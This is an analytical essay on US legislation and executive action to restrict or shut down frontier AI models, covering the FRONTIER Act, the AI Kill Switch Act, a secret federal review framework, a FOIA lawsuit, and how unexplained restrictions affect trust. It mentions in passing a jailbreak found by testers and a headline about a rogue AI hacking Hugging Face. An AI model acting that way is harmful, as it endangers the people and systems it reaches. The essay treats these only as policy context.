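Compulsory reporting helps only with problems the law lists. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report critical incidents, such as stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophic harm, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. A jailbreak that testers find before anyone misuses it isn't on the list, so a report like Amazon's would remain voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act keeps companies' reports out of public records and lets officials reduce a fine when a company admits a violation, but neither protection makes a shutdown less likely.

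The Atlantic Council argues that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. The FRONTIER Act would serve this purpose by requiring the largest developers to give outside verifiers access to their records, staff and systems. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Developers would then gain less by withholding information, but they would choose their own verifiers and might look for lenient ones. To address this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its advice.

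### The bills in the next Congress

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

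Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, not emergency orders.

Democrats may also hesitate to give this president a new power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the catch in Lieu's bill as the Trump administration deciding when to use the kill switch. Yet the administration has already shut down two models without either bill. A law with deadlines and court review would limit the administration's power to do this as well as authorise it, provided that officials couldn't go back to using export law.

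The president might veto such limits. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen House members, might help find some of them.

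Congress can investigate without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will gain subpoena power in January. The promised investigations it lists from late November mostly concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its exports, but they involve the same department. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has promised to investigate "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce". A committee with that aim could also demand the technical evaluation behind the June order and written answers to the 12 questions.

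## What unexplained restrictions cost in trust

The Commerce Department lifted the June order after 18 days, but the administration kept its rules for later cases secret. On 1 August 2026 it finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that Executive Order 14409 had called for. By early December it had apparently not published the text, and no full copy appears to have leaked. Such secrecy can reduce trust that a government will need in an emergency, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

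### The framework finished on 1 August

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that a final framework could end weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary. The final version did not end that uncertainty for most people. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that industry partners would discuss it on 4 August, but gave no details of its contents.

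The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but Constantin reported that the framework itself is not. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over the framework, quotes an official who told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that quote, the official claims the freedom to withhold the framework but names no harm that publishing it would do. Officials might have better reasons. For example, the text could show developers how to avoid a review, or contain confidential information from the companies that commented on it.

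Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on White House meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Protect Democracy's summary of those reports, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but doesn't clearly define either part of that test. During the 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees would have only restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

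Even this outline raises questions that outsiders could help answer. If the limit on employees applies to the people who build safeguards, a developer could lose a month of work on repairs just when testers are finding weaknesses. If the framework covers only closed models, a developer could avoid the review by publishing the weights. Officials may have dealt with both problems in the text.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, citing Semafor's reporting, that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the discussions. This may be innocent, since the largest developers are most likely to have a model that needs review. But a start-up that expects to reach the threshold next year needs to know the rules just as much, and would learn them later than its competitors.

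### Attempts to obtain the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent a public records request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau BIS. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the complete text within 20 business days, along with the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

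The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The group sued all four agencies on 1 September. It asked a federal court in Washington to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the procedure, the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Leaving out the classified material makes the usual national security objection harder to raise.

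The suit may still produce less than the group hopes. Faster processing moves a request up the queue, but agencies can withhold confidential business information and some internal advice. They could black out the names of the companies.

In early September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. These groups probably disagree on how strictly to regulate AI, so their request suggests that people can want to see the rules without agreeing on what they should be. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked administration officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked, among other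 things, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration has published other AI policies in the meantime. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. In December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, including 31 January 2027 for a board-level review of each company's compliance, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. The public can therefore check whether the companies meet their deadlines, but not whether the government follows its own testing procedure.

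### Danger, favouritism or retaliation

When officials give no reasons, outsiders have to guess at their motives from what they already know. When the Commerce Department shut foreign users out of Anthropic's two newest models, ten days after Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, outsiders knew that the company had been fighting the Pentagon since February over its label as a supply chain risk. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. It also quotes Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, who worried about the order's role for officials in choosing trusted partners and said such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

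Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic is real evidence for the suspicion. But it concerned the Pentagon, which later won a separate case, and Commerce had Amazon's report as a reason to act. Within two weeks of the June order, officials asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon at the time, to hold back GPT-5.6 as well. Taken together, these facts make retaliation possible but far from established. (OpenAI received a request, however, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.)

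A simple calculation shows what silence does to an observer in this position. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that officials are retaliating and a 70% chance that they are responding to a real danger. She also expects officials with a real danger to publish a checkable explanation 60% of the time, but retaliating officials to manage one only 10% of the time. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, if the officials say nothing, the chance of retaliation becomes:

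(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49%

If they do publish such an explanation, it becomes:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 7%

The result changes if officials almost never explain themselves. If both kinds of official stay silent 90% of the time, the observer learns nothing from silence and her estimate stays at 30%. This is probably closer to the situation in 2026, because the administration said little about most of its decisions on frontier models. Its silence about the June order is therefore poor evidence of a bad motive. But the habit also hurts honest officials, who lose an easy way to clear themselves.

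Arthur Rothrock, who runs the legal software company Legion LegalTech, gave a customer's account in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit. He said officials switched off a model he used while a competitor kept selling what he understood to be the same capability. Officials then restored access in stages without stating any criteria. He called the sequence "indistinguishable from arbitrary action", but allowed that the secret records might show fair criteria, applied evenly.

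Secrecy raises a similar suspicion of favouritism. Tom Chavez, who founds and invests in AI companies, argued in another statement for the lawsuit that secret rules help established firms because start-ups have no government-relations staff and are not included in private meetings (Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*). The guest lists for the August briefings are consistent with his argument, but they don't show that any start-up lost a customer or an investor as a result.

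Court findings and meeting lists are evidence of what officials did, but they don't measure how many people distrust the government as a result. Most of the documented suspicion comes from critics, litigants and politicians, who might have been suspicious anyway.

### Warnings that people stop believing

If a government shuts down a model without showing why, people may take its next warning less seriously. The best measurements of this effect come from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in American areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. The likely reason is that residents who had sheltered unnecessarily before were slower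 to shelter again.

The comparison with AI is loose. People know by the next morning whether a tornado came, but Fable's customers never learned whether the danger in June was real. Anthropic told them it was minor, and officials told them it was serious. Customers who believed Anthropic will remember a false alarm. If officials were right, they could correct that impression by publishing a summary of what the NSA found, but while they stay silent they lose the credit they earned.

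Some loss of trust may not change what people do. Suppose officials warn a hospital to disconnect a system for a day, which would cost $200,000, and a successful attack would cost $10 million. Disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. A manager who puts the chance at 10% will disconnect the system, and she will still do so if distrust halves her estimate to 5%. Distrust is therefore most dangerous for warnings about unlikely disasters, where even people who trust the government may think the risk is barely high enough to act on.

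Distrust also matters less when officials can compel people. Anthropic, for example, switched off its models in June although it thought the government was mistaken. But a hospital advised to install a repair tonight, or a foreign developer asked to delay a release, can decline. Unexplained restrictions would probably make such refusals more common, but nobody can infer by how much from evidence about tornadoes.

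### Planning around rules nobody can read

Rothrock was doing development work on 12 June when he found that Fable had stopped responding. Two of his engineers were using it, and he had four large projects under way. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable. If it had, he wrote, the product would have gone offline immediately, halting the work of lawyers with court deadlines.

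He said that adopting a model takes a substantial engineering investment, and that switching partway through sets development back by weeks. Since June he has had to consider moving part of his small team from new features to fallbacks, such as other companies' models or models that run on Legion's own machines. Whether that is prudent or wasteful depends on how likely another shutdown is. Suppose a fallback costs $150,000 a year and a shutdown would cost $1 million. The fallback is worth buying if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 15%, but an outsider could plausibly estimate that chance at 2% or 30%.

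Publishing the framework would let Rothrock see whether officials still reserve the right to act without notice, whether business customers have any say, and whether nationality still matters. The last question affects whom he hires, because all of Legion's software developers except Rothrock himself work in Canada. He still wouldn't have an exact probability, since he couldn't have predicted from any rule that Amazon's researchers would find a jailbreak that week.

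Chavez contrasted the secret framework with the privacy laws passed during his career. Those laws put heavy duties on his companies, but he could read them, and some companies he co-founded exist because published rules gave customers problems to solve. He said the June shutdown had hampered product planning at companies in his portfolio. He also said the secrecy made it harder for his firm to deliver one of its new products, which helps businesses choose the right model for each task.

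Both men made their statements under penalty of perjury, which gives the statements some weight, and both said that nobody had paid them to testify. But Protect Democracy chose them because their experience supported its case, and neither gave a figure for lost sales, delayed products or cancelled investments. Their accounts establish that some firms found planning harder, but not how common or costly the problem was.

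In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis counted newspaper articles that mentioned uncertainty about economic policy. When the count rose, American firms that depended heavily on government decisions tended to invest and hire less. The count covers every kind of economic policy uncertainty, including open arguments in Congress over taxes, so it can't isolate the effect of secrecy. The finding still makes Chavez's claim more believable, because companies that build on frontier models now depend on government decisions too.

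### Customers and allies who look elsewhere

Every Fable customer who wanted to keep working in June had to use something else, at least for a while. To find out whether the order did lasting damage, someone would have to compare Anthropic's customers before and after the shutdown and check whether those who left came back. Washington can't switch off a model that runs on a company's own hardware, and several of the strongest models of this kind, including Kimi K3, are Chinese. So an order intended partly to keep American models from China could send some customers to Chinese ones. Rothrock wrote that he was considering such a move, but didn't say he had made it.

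Foreign governments have similar reasons to look for alternatives, but the European Union's first fallback was an OpenAI model, which depends on the same government. Allied countries could also negotiate guarantees of access or pay for their own models. Negotiating is harder while Conner's question about foreign governments has no public answer.

Many people abroad were wary of American control over AI before the June order. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries. A median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. These figures provide a useful baseline for measuring the effect of later events, but they measure only attitudes, and a government that distrusts Washington may keep buying American models because they are the best.

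A clearer example of switching comes from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of controlled weapons. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. The buyers could read the rules and still avoided American suppliers. If customers leave Anthropic or OpenAI, some will leave because the government can cut them off at all, and a good explanation wouldn't bring those customers back.

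### Do explanations raise trust?

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues report an experiment in which more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark read different descriptions of a vaccine. Frank information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

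This suggests that when a government restricts a model, candour can reduce support for that decision but protect the credibility of later ones. If Commerce had admitted in June that other models could find some of the same flaws that Fable could, more people might have opposed the order, but they might also have been more willing to believe the next one. The comparison with vaccines is imperfect, though, because people decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated, and nobody asked Fable's customers for their consent.

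Other experiments are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) gave people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about government decisions. The extra information had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it. Readers who learn how officials reached a decision may discover that the process was hurried or the evidence thin. A detailed account of 12 June, with its 90-minute deadline and disputed phone calls, could easily have reduced trust for the same reason.

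A weak reason can work well when little is at stake. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask 120 people at a photocopier to let them go first. For five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told only that the person had to make copies. For 20 pages, 24% agreed when given no reason, the same share as when told only that the person had to make copies, and 42% agreed when told about the rush. The experiment measured compliance with a stranger over a few minutes, so it offers little direct evidence about trust in a government. But it suggests that people may accept a phrase such as "national security threat" when they lose access for an afternoon, and examine it much more closely when the shutdown threatens their business.

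### When people accept secrecy

People don't demand reasons from every authority. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind tested when people care whether an authority listens to them before it decides, in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (1998). Being heard mattered a great deal to participants who knew nothing about the authority's trustworthiness, and much less to those who already knew whether they could trust it. By the same logic, an agency with a long record of sound decisions could probably restrict a model with a brief notice and meet little resistance. The Commerce Department had no such record in June, because it had never restricted a frontier model before. An explanation would also do little for people who already believe that the administration retaliates against its critics, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*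 (2026) alleges.

Restrictions can also be popular with people who know little about the reasons for them. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew reported that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The same year, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. An official could reasonably conclude that most voters would support taking a dangerous model offline and would never read the notice.

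These surveys took place before the June order and asked about regulation in general. Someone who favours safety rules may feel differently when an order shuts off the program she uses for her accounts. In the same Pew survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 58% worried that regulation would not go far enough, at least a fifth of those surveyed held both views. People in that group may well approve of a shutdown and still want someone outside the administration to check the evidence for it.
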